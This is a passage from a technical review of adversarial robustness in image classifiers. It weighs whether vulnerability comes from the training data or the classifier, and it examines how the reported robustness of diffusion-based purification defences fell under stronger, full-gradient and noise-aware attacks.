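The second point was necessary only because the classifier had changed. Unlike a stored dataset, adversarial training can respond to such a change. If the defender had kept only $(-0.89, 0.11)$, a new classifier with $w = -10$ would fit the stored data perfectly and still be vulnerable on the other side. This may be why stored datasets protect classifiers so much less than adversarial training does.

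Wu and colleagues' baselines support this reading. They fine-tuned a classifier on stored, correctly labelled adversarial examples made against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 48.21%, not far below their full method's 54.74%. When they made the stored examples against a robust classifier instead, robust accuracy was only 10.51%.

The plane example suggests why. A robust classifier such as $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ ignores $y$, so an attack on it changes only $x$ and moves A to $(-0.89, 0)$. All the training points still lie on $y = 0$, so they still do not constrain the weight on $y$. Useful examples have to fill the gaps in the training data where an ordinary classifier would make mistakes, and attacks on a robust classifier do not produce such examples.

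These gaps differ from the ones in Lindqvist's account, which lie within the manifold. The added points in the plane example, and nearly all of the noise in the Squiggles experiment, lie off the manifold, where more natural data would not reach. "Filling" is also a loose description, because the region within an $L_\infty$ budget of a CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners and training covers a tiny fraction of them. Adversarial training works only because a network that learns the right label at a few of the worst points tends to get many others right.

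### Reuse, and what the builder needs

The main argument for a robust dataset is that one party can do the heavy computation once for everyone else. Wu and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 dataset in about two hours on a single GPU, and fine-tuning a classifier on it took at most ten minutes. By their account, adversarial training takes more than a day on the same hardware. A dataset is also easier to share than a trained network because it doesn't depend on a particular architecture or software framework.

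The time comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Building the dataset requires ten attack steps on each batch, much as adversarial training does, so the saving must come largely from a shorter run. A short adversarial fine-tuning run from the same ordinary classifier would be a better comparison. Wu and colleagues exclude adversarial training from their baselines because it produces a classifier rather than a dataset.

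These datasets also do not always transfer to other architectures. Wu and colleagues built their dataset with a ResNet-18 and found that it still worked for a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, larger versions of the same design. The adv-KIP images transferred less reliably. A ResNet-20 trained on them scored 0.20% even under PGD, although other networks trained on them had appeared to resist that attack.

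Most of these methods also need an existing defence to build the data. Ilyas and colleagues started with a network that had 82.48% robust accuracy, and networks trained on the resulting dataset reached 48.20%, so anyone who can use the original network directly would do better to keep it. Wu and colleagues, adv-KIP and C²R all generate attacks during construction, which requires choosing a norm and a perturbation budget in advance. GUARD avoids attacks but has to train a network on the full dataset with its curvature penalty. Noise needs neither attacks nor a robust network, but it needs far more data and suits only small perturbation budgets. People who reuse an existing dataset avoid this work, but they have to trust whoever altered the images.

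## Whether the data or the classifier is at fault

Reshaping the data makes sense as a defence only if the data contribute to the classifier's vulnerability, which they could do in two ways. They may contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse, in which case every learner trained only for clean accuracy will tend to become vulnerable. Or they may not constrain how the classifier behaves along directions in which natural images don't vary, so that a better learner could be robust on the same images.

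### Transferability as evidence

Lindqvist and Izmailov blame the data because adversarial examples transfer between very different classifiers, which they say have only the dataset in common. Transfer suggests a shared cause, but that cause need not be the dataset, because the classifiers have other things in common. They have the same input dimension, which on CIFAR-10 gives an attacker 3,072 values to change. They also share a loosely similar objective. Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and neural networks learn in different ways, but all of them fit the labels of clean images, and ordinarily nothing penalises an answer that flips after a tiny change. Many may also favour simple functions, which alone could lead them to put their boundaries in similar places.

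Networks trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different attacks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small network on data from a single distribution, changing only the random starting weights. When the input features were independent of each other, every copy was vulnerable, but attacks made for one fooled another only 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, the transfer rate was 98%. So the data can strongly affect whether attacks transfer, but low transfer doesn't mean that the networks are safe.

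Ilyas and colleagues held the dataset fixed and varied the classifier. They made adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 and tried them on other architectures, which were fooled at different rates. In a separate experiment, the architectures that had been fooled most often also learned best from the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer when two classifiers pick up similar non-robust features, which depends on the classifiers as well as the data.

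Transferability counts against one explanation that blames only the classifier, namely that its vulnerability comes from weights left over from random initialisation. In the plane example, the classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x + 10y)$ mislabels A once an attacker moves it to $(-1, 0.11)$. If the weight of 10 is left over from initialisation, a second network could just as easily have a weight of −10. That network would give the attacked point a score of $-1 - 1.1 = -2.1$ and label it correctly. Random leftover weights can make every network vulnerable, but they don't explain why different networks share adversarial examples. Something has to give the weights the same sign, and a pattern in the data could do that.

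### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which the data reward fragility. Two classes follow normal distributions with means $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the most accurate classifier is

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbf{x}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \boldsymbol{\mu}\big)$$

Suppose the first coordinate has mean ±1 and variance 1, and the second, independent of it, has mean ±0.1 and variance 0.001. Dividing each mean by its variance gives weights of 1 and 100. The second coordinate gets the larger weight because it is the better predictor. A classifier with these weights is right about 99.95% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only the first coordinate. But a typical positive input, $(1, 0.1)$, has a score of 11, and lowering its second coordinate by 0.12 makes the score −1. A better learning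 algorithm would not help, because this classifier is already the most accurate one.

To find out whether photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and gave the result that class's label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the perturbation linking it to that label. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

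"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) trained a new classifier on images that had been perturbed to make an existing classifier predict a target class, then labelled with that class. When the targets were chosen at random, the new classifier scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the target depended on the original class, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A classifier that relied on the visible features of dogs would then have mislabelled ordinary dogs, but the new classifier still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

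This is the best evidence that classifiers gain accuracy by using fragile features in the data, and leaked visible features do not explain it. Goh found that some visible features leak into the random version and could give a small amount of accuracy, but in the stricter version any such leak would lower accuracy. The evidence does not cover every adversarial example, since Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and are useless for training a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

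### Recoding the images

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, start from the fact that an invertible change to the inputs leaves the best possible clean accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the change before classifying. The change may still affect robust accuracy, because it can alter the distances between classes.

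In their example, inputs spread evenly over a cube with $d$ dimensions, with every value between 0 and 1. In one version, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. An $L_\infty$ attack succeeds on inputs within $\epsilon$ of that boundary, which is a share of $2\epsilon$. An invertible map then rearranges the points so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds $d/2$. An attacker can now shift every value at once, and succeeds on a share of at least

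$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

With CIFAR-10's dimension and usual perturbation budget, the share rises from about 6% to at least 92%, even though a perfect classifier exists in both versions.

The example shows that robustness depends on how the data encode a task, but it is a poor model of attacks on photographs, such as the panda that a network mislabels, where a person sees no change of class. In the example, the perfect classifier's boundary is the true one, so an attack that crosses it changes the class. The attack counts as a success only because the definition of robust error keeps the old label.

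Ding and colleagues' experiments are closer to the practical problem. They rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which hardly alters how the digits look, and used a training method that gives a proven upper limit on the error under any attack within the budget. The limit was 37.70% on the original digits and 3.00% on the rounded ones, where clean accuracy was 97.65%. Part of the difference may come from how tight the proof is. But rounding also creates a real advantage, because a classifier that rounds its inputs can undo any $L_\infty$ change smaller than 0.5.

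They also made MNIST less binary by smoothing it, and made CIFAR-10 more binary with a saturation function that pushes each pixel value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Setting $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged, and larger values saturate it more. Across these variants, ordinary networks had similar clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied significantly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still calls this sensitivity a critical finding.

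Ding and colleagues' experiments show that the data affect robustness, but a defender who saturates incoming images does not get the benefit. They trained and attacked each network on the transformed images, so they measured the attacker's budget after the transformation, whereas a real attacker changes the photograph first. With $p = 8$, saturation turns an increase of 8/255 in a mid-grey pixel into an increase of about 0.25, which is eight times as large.

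### Directions that the data leave free

In the experiments on letters and circles, ordinary attacks left the natural data manifold almost at a right angle. Kindermans and Staats tested how much attacks depend on leaving it. A program generates every Squiggles image from a list of numbers, so they could keep their attack on the manifold by changing those numbers instead of the pixels, then recompute the true label.

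The most effective of nine sizes of on-manifold attack left accuracy at 94.8%, while an attack on the pixels had reduced the same network's accuracy to 12.86%. The sizes of the two kinds of attack are measured in different units, but no on-manifold attack came close to the damage done by a nearly invisible change to the pixels. The on-manifold errors were also more understandable, because they tended to involve curves close to the true boundary between crossing and not crossing.

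This result is a problem for Lindqvist's idea that gaps in the sampled manifold cause the weakness. The network did well almost everywhere on the manifold, so there was little sign of gaps. The result also suggests that vulnerability can arise without non-robust features. Kindermans and Staats designed the data to avoid accidental correlations with the label, although drawing the curves as pixels could still have introduced some.

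Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel's dimpled manifold model gives a possible mechanism. Training first brings the decision boundary close to the whole image manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples so that each training image is on the correct side. The boundary therefore passes just above some images and just below others, so a short step perpendicular to the manifold crosses it. The data determine which side of the boundary each image must be on, but not how far from it.

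The off-manifold explanation is incomplete, since Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold as well. Even if the original data only allowed the weakness and did not cause it, a defender can still succeed by changing the data. Training on noisy images fixed most of the problem on Squiggles by supplying labels in directions that had none.

### Superposition

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. A feature here is a property that a network represents as a direction in its internal activations. When a network has more features than dimensions, which is called superposition, these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Activating one feature then partly activates others, and this unwanted activation is called interference.

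Suppose a network has four classes but only two hidden dimensions. Each class has one input value as evidence, and the true label is the class with the largest value. The network represents the classes as four directions at right angles or opposite to each other, which gives the scores

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_3, \quad z_2 = x_2 - x_4, \quad z_3 = x_3 - x_1, \quad z_4 = x_4 - x_2$$

The input $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ belongs to class 1, and the network classifies it correctly because $z_1 = 0.4$ and $z_2 = 0.3$. An attacker changes each value by 0.03, to $(0.47, 0.43, 0.13, 0.07)$. The true label is still 1, but $z_1$ is now 0.34 and $z_2$ is 0.36, so the network predicts class 2. Half of the shift came from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should have been irrelevant. A network with four hidden dimensions could use the values directly as scores, and the same attack would fail.

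Stevinson and colleagues studied larger versions of this task. Let $\mathbf{W}_e$ be the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden dimensions, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the direction that the network uses to score class $j$. They prove that the best $L_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

$$\mathbf{W}_e^\top(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

PGD found almost the same attacks, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

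The formula also explains the transfer results. Rotating all the hidden directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so attacks transfer between networks that arrange the classes in the same way. Strong correlations in the data forced different networks into nearly the same arrangement, which varied by chance when the features were independent. The limited number of dimensions caused the vulnerability, and the data determined which attacks worked.

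Their evidence from image classifiers is less direct. They put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and compared how an attack shifted each class's score with the shifts that the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Some of this follows from the algebra, because each score is a fixed linear function of the narrow layer, so with two dimensions an attack has only two independent ways to move all ten scores. The correlation also describes the form of an attack, not how often attacks succeed. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have enough dimensions for ten classes and still get 0% accuracy against attacks at 8/255, so crowding among the output classes can't be the main cause there, although features in earlier layers may still interfere.

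Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When each feature is active less often, the network packs in more of them. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition in networks trained on equally sparse data.

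However, they controlled superposition by changing the data, specifically how often features were active. They argue that this should bias the comparison against their conclusion, since fewer active features should make a network more robust. Even so, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the data stayed the same and only the network's superposition changed.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to describe a network's activations with a few active features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of non-robust ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may also discard fine detail, which would leave the autoencoder less to describe. PGD attacks increased the number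 of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, which is expected if attacks exploit interference. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network.

Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a second network can learn from. If so, a non-robust feature need not be a separate pattern in the photographs. The same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

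The explanations that blame the classifier also imply conflicting fixes. Melamed and colleagues recommend penalising large weights. Stronger weight decay has a similar effect, but in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers it reduced the effective number of hidden dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation with predicted interference from 0.14 to 0.79. A penalty might reduce leftover sensitivity while increasing interference, and comparing robust accuracy would show which effect is larger.

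### The dimension of a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues compare the images that people would assign to a class with the inputs that a network assigns to it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as the set of all inputs that it assigns to $c$ with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{\mathbf{x} \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values. To sample this set, they start from uniform random noise, change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of class $c$, and stop when it passes the threshold. They then measure how widely the samples spread. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

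$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio weights directions by how much the samples vary along them. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, but if one has a hundredth of the other's variance, the ratio is about 1.02.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For CLIP at full resolution, it was above 135,000 out of 150,528. CLIP's perceptual manifold for a string of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept an enormous number of inputs that no person would, and that almost any image is therefore close to every class.

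The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which measures the perceptual manifold's extent. Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold of a continuous classifier has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the confidence above 90%. The sampling starts from noise, and a million samples of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, so the search probably had to alter the noise very little before the network became confident. This supports the claim that the set comes close to almost every point, but it is weaker evidence about the set's shape.

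Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the effect of dimension with a simple model, in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid. In the $d$ directions in which it does extend, the point is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers $R_{\text{eff}}$ of that distance, where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of its radii.

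With $D = 3{,}072$ and $d = 10$, the expected squared distance is about 510. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues give a figure of about 50. The formula gives about 11 for the radii they used, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its short axes. Either way, the distance falls sharply as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. But an attack at 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3, so the model doesn't show that attacks at the usual budget must exist.

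They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Random noise was also further from these manifolds. In one of the most robust networks, the deer, dog and horse classes had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from their manifolds looked like the animals. Almost all the samples from higher-dimensional manifolds looked like noise.

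The relationship is loose at some levels. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. Although it had become much more robust, at least one of its classes stayed almost as high-dimensional as in the standard network.

The correlation also does not show that lowering the dimension causes robustness. None of these networks were trained to reduce the dimension. Most were trained on adversarial examples, which could have produced both the lower dimension and the robustness. The smaller region may also be a result of robustness, because a robust network must keep each class's region away from images of other classes.

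The fixed 90% confidence threshold is another possible explanation. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of 60% to 70%, so a typical photograph of a truck lies outside such a network's perceptual manifold for trucks. Halving all of a network's scores before turning them into probabilities changes no labels and leaves robust accuracy the same, but fewer inputs reach the threshold, so the perceptual manifold shrinks. A fairer comparison would match the networks' confidence first.

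If the relationship is causal, it mostly suggests that the classifier is at fault. Natural images of one class have a ratio of about 10 regardless of the network, while the ratios of networks for the same task range from about 3,060 to 250. The data may still help close the gap. Some of the strongest defences train on extra images from diffusion models, and Salvatore and colleagues suggest that this works by bringing the perceptual manifold closer to the real data.

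### Input dimension

Some theories hold that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, whatever the classifier. They generally assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested that assumption by fitting a box around the images of each class and measuring its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space. The estimate required many altered copies of each picture, which makes the exact values uncertain, but photographs are clearly far from evenly spread. The proofs of inevitability therefore don't usefully apply to them, and a robust classifier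 may well exist.

Existing classifiers still became easier to fool as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels on each side and trained 192 networks across three datasets, four architectures and four training or defence methods. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For one adversarially trained network on the seed pictures, the required change fell by a factor of about 30, from $6.67 \times 10^{-4}$ at the lowest resolution to $2.19 \times 10^{-5}$ at the highest.

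The total $L_2$ change for that network rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, because the largest pictures have about 39 times as many values as the smallest. Change per pixel is the better guide to what a person would notice, and by that measure high resolution clearly helps the attacker. The subject of each picture stayed the same, which suggests that input dimension is a factor. All classifiers for a dataset share it, and Lindqvist and Izmailov overlook it in their argument. But larger pictures also contain finer detail, some of which may be fragile and predictive. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible.

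### An experiment to separate the explanations

The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence that the data contributes to adversarial vulnerability, because the classifier learned something true about photographs from perturbations alone. In the Squiggles experiment, the network stayed fragile despite an almost unlimited supply of clean, correctly labelled images, which is the strongest evidence that the classifier contributes too. Both mechanisms probably operate in photographs, in unknown proportions.

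Squiggles would be a good place to measure the two causes separately, since its manifold is known. Kindermans and Staats suggest varying the non-robust features in the data. A researcher could add a faint pattern that predicts the label to half of the training sets, then train some of the networks on each kind of set with a penalty on sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data. If unconstrained directions are the main cause, the penalty should make networks robust with or without the pattern. If fragile patterns are the main cause, networks trained with the pattern should stay vulnerable despite the penalty, and attacks should exploit the pattern and transfer between networks. The test would need several kinds of attack, because Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes where a classifier is vulnerable from whether a particular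 attack can reach that weakness.

For photographs, the most useful test would change the classifier and leave the data alone. Researchers could train networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without adversarial examples, while directly penalising the dimension of the networks' perceptual manifolds. They could then match the networks' confidence and attack them with full knowledge of the method. A large rise in robust accuracy would show that a classifier can be made robust without reshaping the images. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy did not rise, the correlation across the 18 networks would be a side effect of how they were trained, and the case for changing the data would be stronger.

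## Whether preserving defences really preserve the manifold

Nie and colleagues described their diffusion purifier, DiffPure, as recovering clean images from adversarial ones, which is what a preserving defence aims to do. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that the purified images were, on average, further from the originals than the attacked images had been.

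### Where purified images end up

Liu and Wei attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and purified them with DDPM, a standard diffusion model that adds fresh noise at every reverse step. The attack moved images an average $L_2$ distance of 1.077 from the originals. Adding noise increased that distance to about 9, and the reverse steps reduced it only to 3.641. Structural similarity, a measure of perceptual likeness that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. On ImageNet, purification increased the $L_2$ distance from about 3.5 to 17.7.

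These distances rule out an exact projection, which would land at most twice as far from the original as the attacked image was, a limit of 2.154 here. Two variants of the purifier also exceeded this limit. Skipping the initial noise and running only the reverse steps gave outputs 3.078 from the original. DDIM, which adds no noise during the reverse steps, gave outputs 2.810 away.

Nearly all the distance comes from the purifier redrawing the picture, which it would also do to a clean photograph, so the extra distance doesn't mean that the attack survived. When Liu and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of about the same size, the purified images were 3.598 from the originals, almost exactly as far as with the attack. A truck redrawn with slightly different reflections is far from the original in pixel space but is still a natural picture of a truck.

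A weaker claim is that purification makes attacked images as a group look more like clean ones. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features a trained network extracts from two sets of images. Purification reduced the FID between attacked and clean images, but the settings with the lowest FID were not reliably the most robust, as some of their CIFAR-10 results show. The last two columns give the compression rate, explained below, and robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the purifier's noise.

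| Purifier and number of reverse steps | FID | Compression rate | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 10 | 0.245 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
| Reverse only, 20 | 0.150 | 0.355 | 3.5 |
| DDIM, 100 | 0.145 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| DDPM, 100 | 0.140 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| Reverse only, 100 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 34.9 |
| DDPM, 150 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 35.3 |
| Reverse only, 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 43.0 |

The most robust setting in the table has the second-highest FID. Distance in CLIP's representation, which depends more on what a picture shows, predicted robustness no better. By this measure, 150 steps of purification left images further from their originals than the attack had, yet 150 steps was the most robust setting for each purifier.

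### A smaller neighbourhood in a different place

Two runs of a diffusion purifier on the same image give different results because each run draws different noise. Liu and Wei separated this effect from that of the attack by fixing the random seeds, so that every run drew the same noise. Let $\xi$ be all the noise drawn in one run and $f_\xi$ the purifier with that noise. Once $\xi$ is fixed, $f_\xi$ is a deterministic function.

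They then purified many slightly altered copies of one image. Before purification, the copies were on average 1.004 from their centre. This distance rose to 3.282 when each run used fresh noise and fell to 0.241 when every run used the same noise. The purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as the alterations did.

With its noise fixed, then, the purifier moves the whole neighbourhood of $\mathbf{x}$ to a new place, centred on the purified clean image $f_\xi(\mathbf{x})$, and shrinks it. Liu and Wei measure the shrinking with the compression rate:

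$$\mathrm{CR}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \frac{\|f_\xi(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - f_\xi(\mathbf{x})\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|}$$

A rate of 1 means a change passes through the purifier at full size, and a lower rate means stronger compression. The rate is averaged over random changes the same size as the attack, which requires no gradients.

The rate helps predict robust accuracy because it gives the size of the attack that reaches the classifier. At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier at roughly 1.8/255. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how close the purified image is to the classifier's decision boundary. For each purified clean image, Liu and Wei found the smallest change that would fool the classifier alone, then counted the images for which this change was larger than the shrunken attack. The predicted robust accuracy was 26.0% for DDPM with 100 steps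 (measured 23.7%), 10.6% for DDIM (measured 10.9%), and 40.9% for the reverse-only version (measured 34.9%).

The relationship is S-shaped. Robust accuracy stays close to zero until the rate falls to about 0.3, then climbs steeply around 0.2, where the shrunken attack is too small to make the model misclassify many of the images.

This is a much better account than distance from the original, but it has gaps. The rate is an average over random directions, but an attacker looks for the direction that shrinks least, which may be why two of the three predictions were too high. The CIFAR-10 results also come from only one diffusion model and one classifier. For ImageNet, the theory predicts 42.2% for DDPM, but Liu and Wei's fixed-noise attack had already reduced a diffusion purifier to 29.5%. That gap is large, although the two tests may have used different set-ups, since their clean accuracies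 differ.

Compression alone can't be sufficient either. A purifier that turned every picture into the same grey square would have a rate of 0 but would be useless. The purified clean images also have to remain recognisable to the classifier.

### Why off-manifold changes shrink

When diffusion purification uses fixed noise, most of the compression of the difference between a clean image and its attacked version happens in the reverse steps. The usual explanation, that the added noise drowns out the attack, can't be right in this case, because the purifier adds the same noise to both images and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The forward process also scales both images down slightly, but Liu and Wei calculate that this reduces the difference only to about 0.90 of its original size, far too little to matter.

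Each reverse step moves an image towards higher density. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ along direction $i$. A step of size $h$ then multiplies any displacement along that direction by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The step hardly changes the displacement where natural images vary a lot and $\sigma_i^2$ is large, but it pushes hard towards the centre where they vary very little, because the density falls off sharply there.

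In the plane example, let the data have a variance of 1 along $x$ and 0.01 along $y$, so that the manifold is slightly thick. With $h = 0.002$, each step multiplies $x$ by 0.998 and $y$ by 0.8. After ten steps, the attacked point $(-1, 0.11)$ has moved to about $(-0.98, 0.012)$. The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x + 10y)$ correctly labels it A, since $x + 10y$ is about −0.86. If the attacker had instead pushed A along the manifold to $(0.1, 0)$, ten steps would leave it at about $(0.098, 0)$, still on B's side.

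A diffusion model's reverse step has a similar effect. With the noise fixed, it multiplies a small displacement along direction $i$ by approximately

$$\kappa_t\,(1 - \gamma_t \lambda_i)$$

where $\kappa_t$ is close to 1, $\gamma_t$ is the size of the step, and $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which the model's estimate of the noise changes along that direction. When Liu and Wei followed a random perturbation through the reverse steps, it shrank quickly at first and then more slowly. This is what one would expect if the off-manifold part disappears first and what remains lies mostly along the manifold.

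The result is partly true by definition, because Liu and Wei call a direction on-manifold if the model compresses it little and off-manifold if the model compresses it a lot. Both terms therefore refer to the manifold the model has learned, which may differ from the real one. It is more informative that a typical perturbation shrinks so much, because this means the model strongly compresses most directions, although an attacker can still search for those it doesn't.

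### How the reported robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Later evaluations found much lower accuracy, partly because they used better attacks and partly because some gave the attacker more information.

The first problem was that an exact gradient has to pass through every purification step, and storing the intermediate calculations takes more memory than most graphics cards have, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used full gradients averaged over 20 runs, which reduced the figure to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with a similar attack.

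*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes an attack that stores only the image and noise at each step, then recomputes the rest one step at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 42.75%, whereas BPDA had left it at 86.08% on CIFAR-10, so a weak attack can make the defence look about twice as robust as it is. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier to 22%, compared with the 40.93% first reported, although this test used only 100 images.

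In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead gave the attacker the noise used in purification. With a smaller diffusion model than DiffPure's, robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker had to guess the noise, 45.41% when it knew only the noise added at the start, 35.25% when it knew only the noise from the reverse steps, and 16.80% when it knew both. Liu and Wei ran a similar test, in which robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%.

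The table lists the main differences between the CIFAR-10 tests, all at 8/255. "Runs" is the number of purification runs the attacker averaged the gradient over.

| Evaluation | Purifier | Attack | Attacker knows the noise | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | No | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | No | 46.84 |
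| Du and colleagues | DiffPure | Adaptive-step PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | No | 42.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs | No | 47.27 |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 20 steps | Yes | 16.80 |
| Liu and Wei | DDPM | PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | No | 71.9 |
| Liu and Wei | DDPM | PGD, 40 steps, 15 runs | No | 59.3 |
| Liu and Wei | DDPM | PGD, 40 steps | Yes | 23.7 |

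The fall from 70.64% to about 46% corrects for a first attack that was too weak, since the defence and the attacker's knowledge stayed the same. The further fall to 16.80% is not the same kind of correction, because the attacker has new knowledge and the purifier is slightly different.

The fall from 71.9% to 23.7% also overstates the effect of knowing the noise, because the attack behind the higher figure did not average its gradients. Averaging alone reduced that figure to 59.3%. This is still well above the other results, perhaps because Liu and Wei moved only a thirtieth of the budget at each step, so 40 steps could barely cross the allowed range. Liu and colleagues moved a quarter of the budget at each step.

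### Whether the attacker should know the noise

Liu and Wei argue that the usual test is flawed when the defence is random. An attack that averages gradients over many runs targets the purifier's average behaviour, but the test then uses one new run with its own noise. They regard this as a transfer attack, in which an attack developed on one system is used against another. Perturbations from the averaged attack had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with those from an attack that knew the noise, where 1 would mean the same direction.

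They explain why this matters with a simple geometric model. Near a typical image, a perturbation fools the classifier if it goes far enough in one direction, while movement in other directions has little effect. At a cosine similarity of 0.17, only 17% of the attack's length points in the most damaging direction. They checked the model on an undefended classifier by gradually turning random perturbations towards the adversarial direction. On most images, accuracy fell abruptly at a certain angle, as the model predicts.

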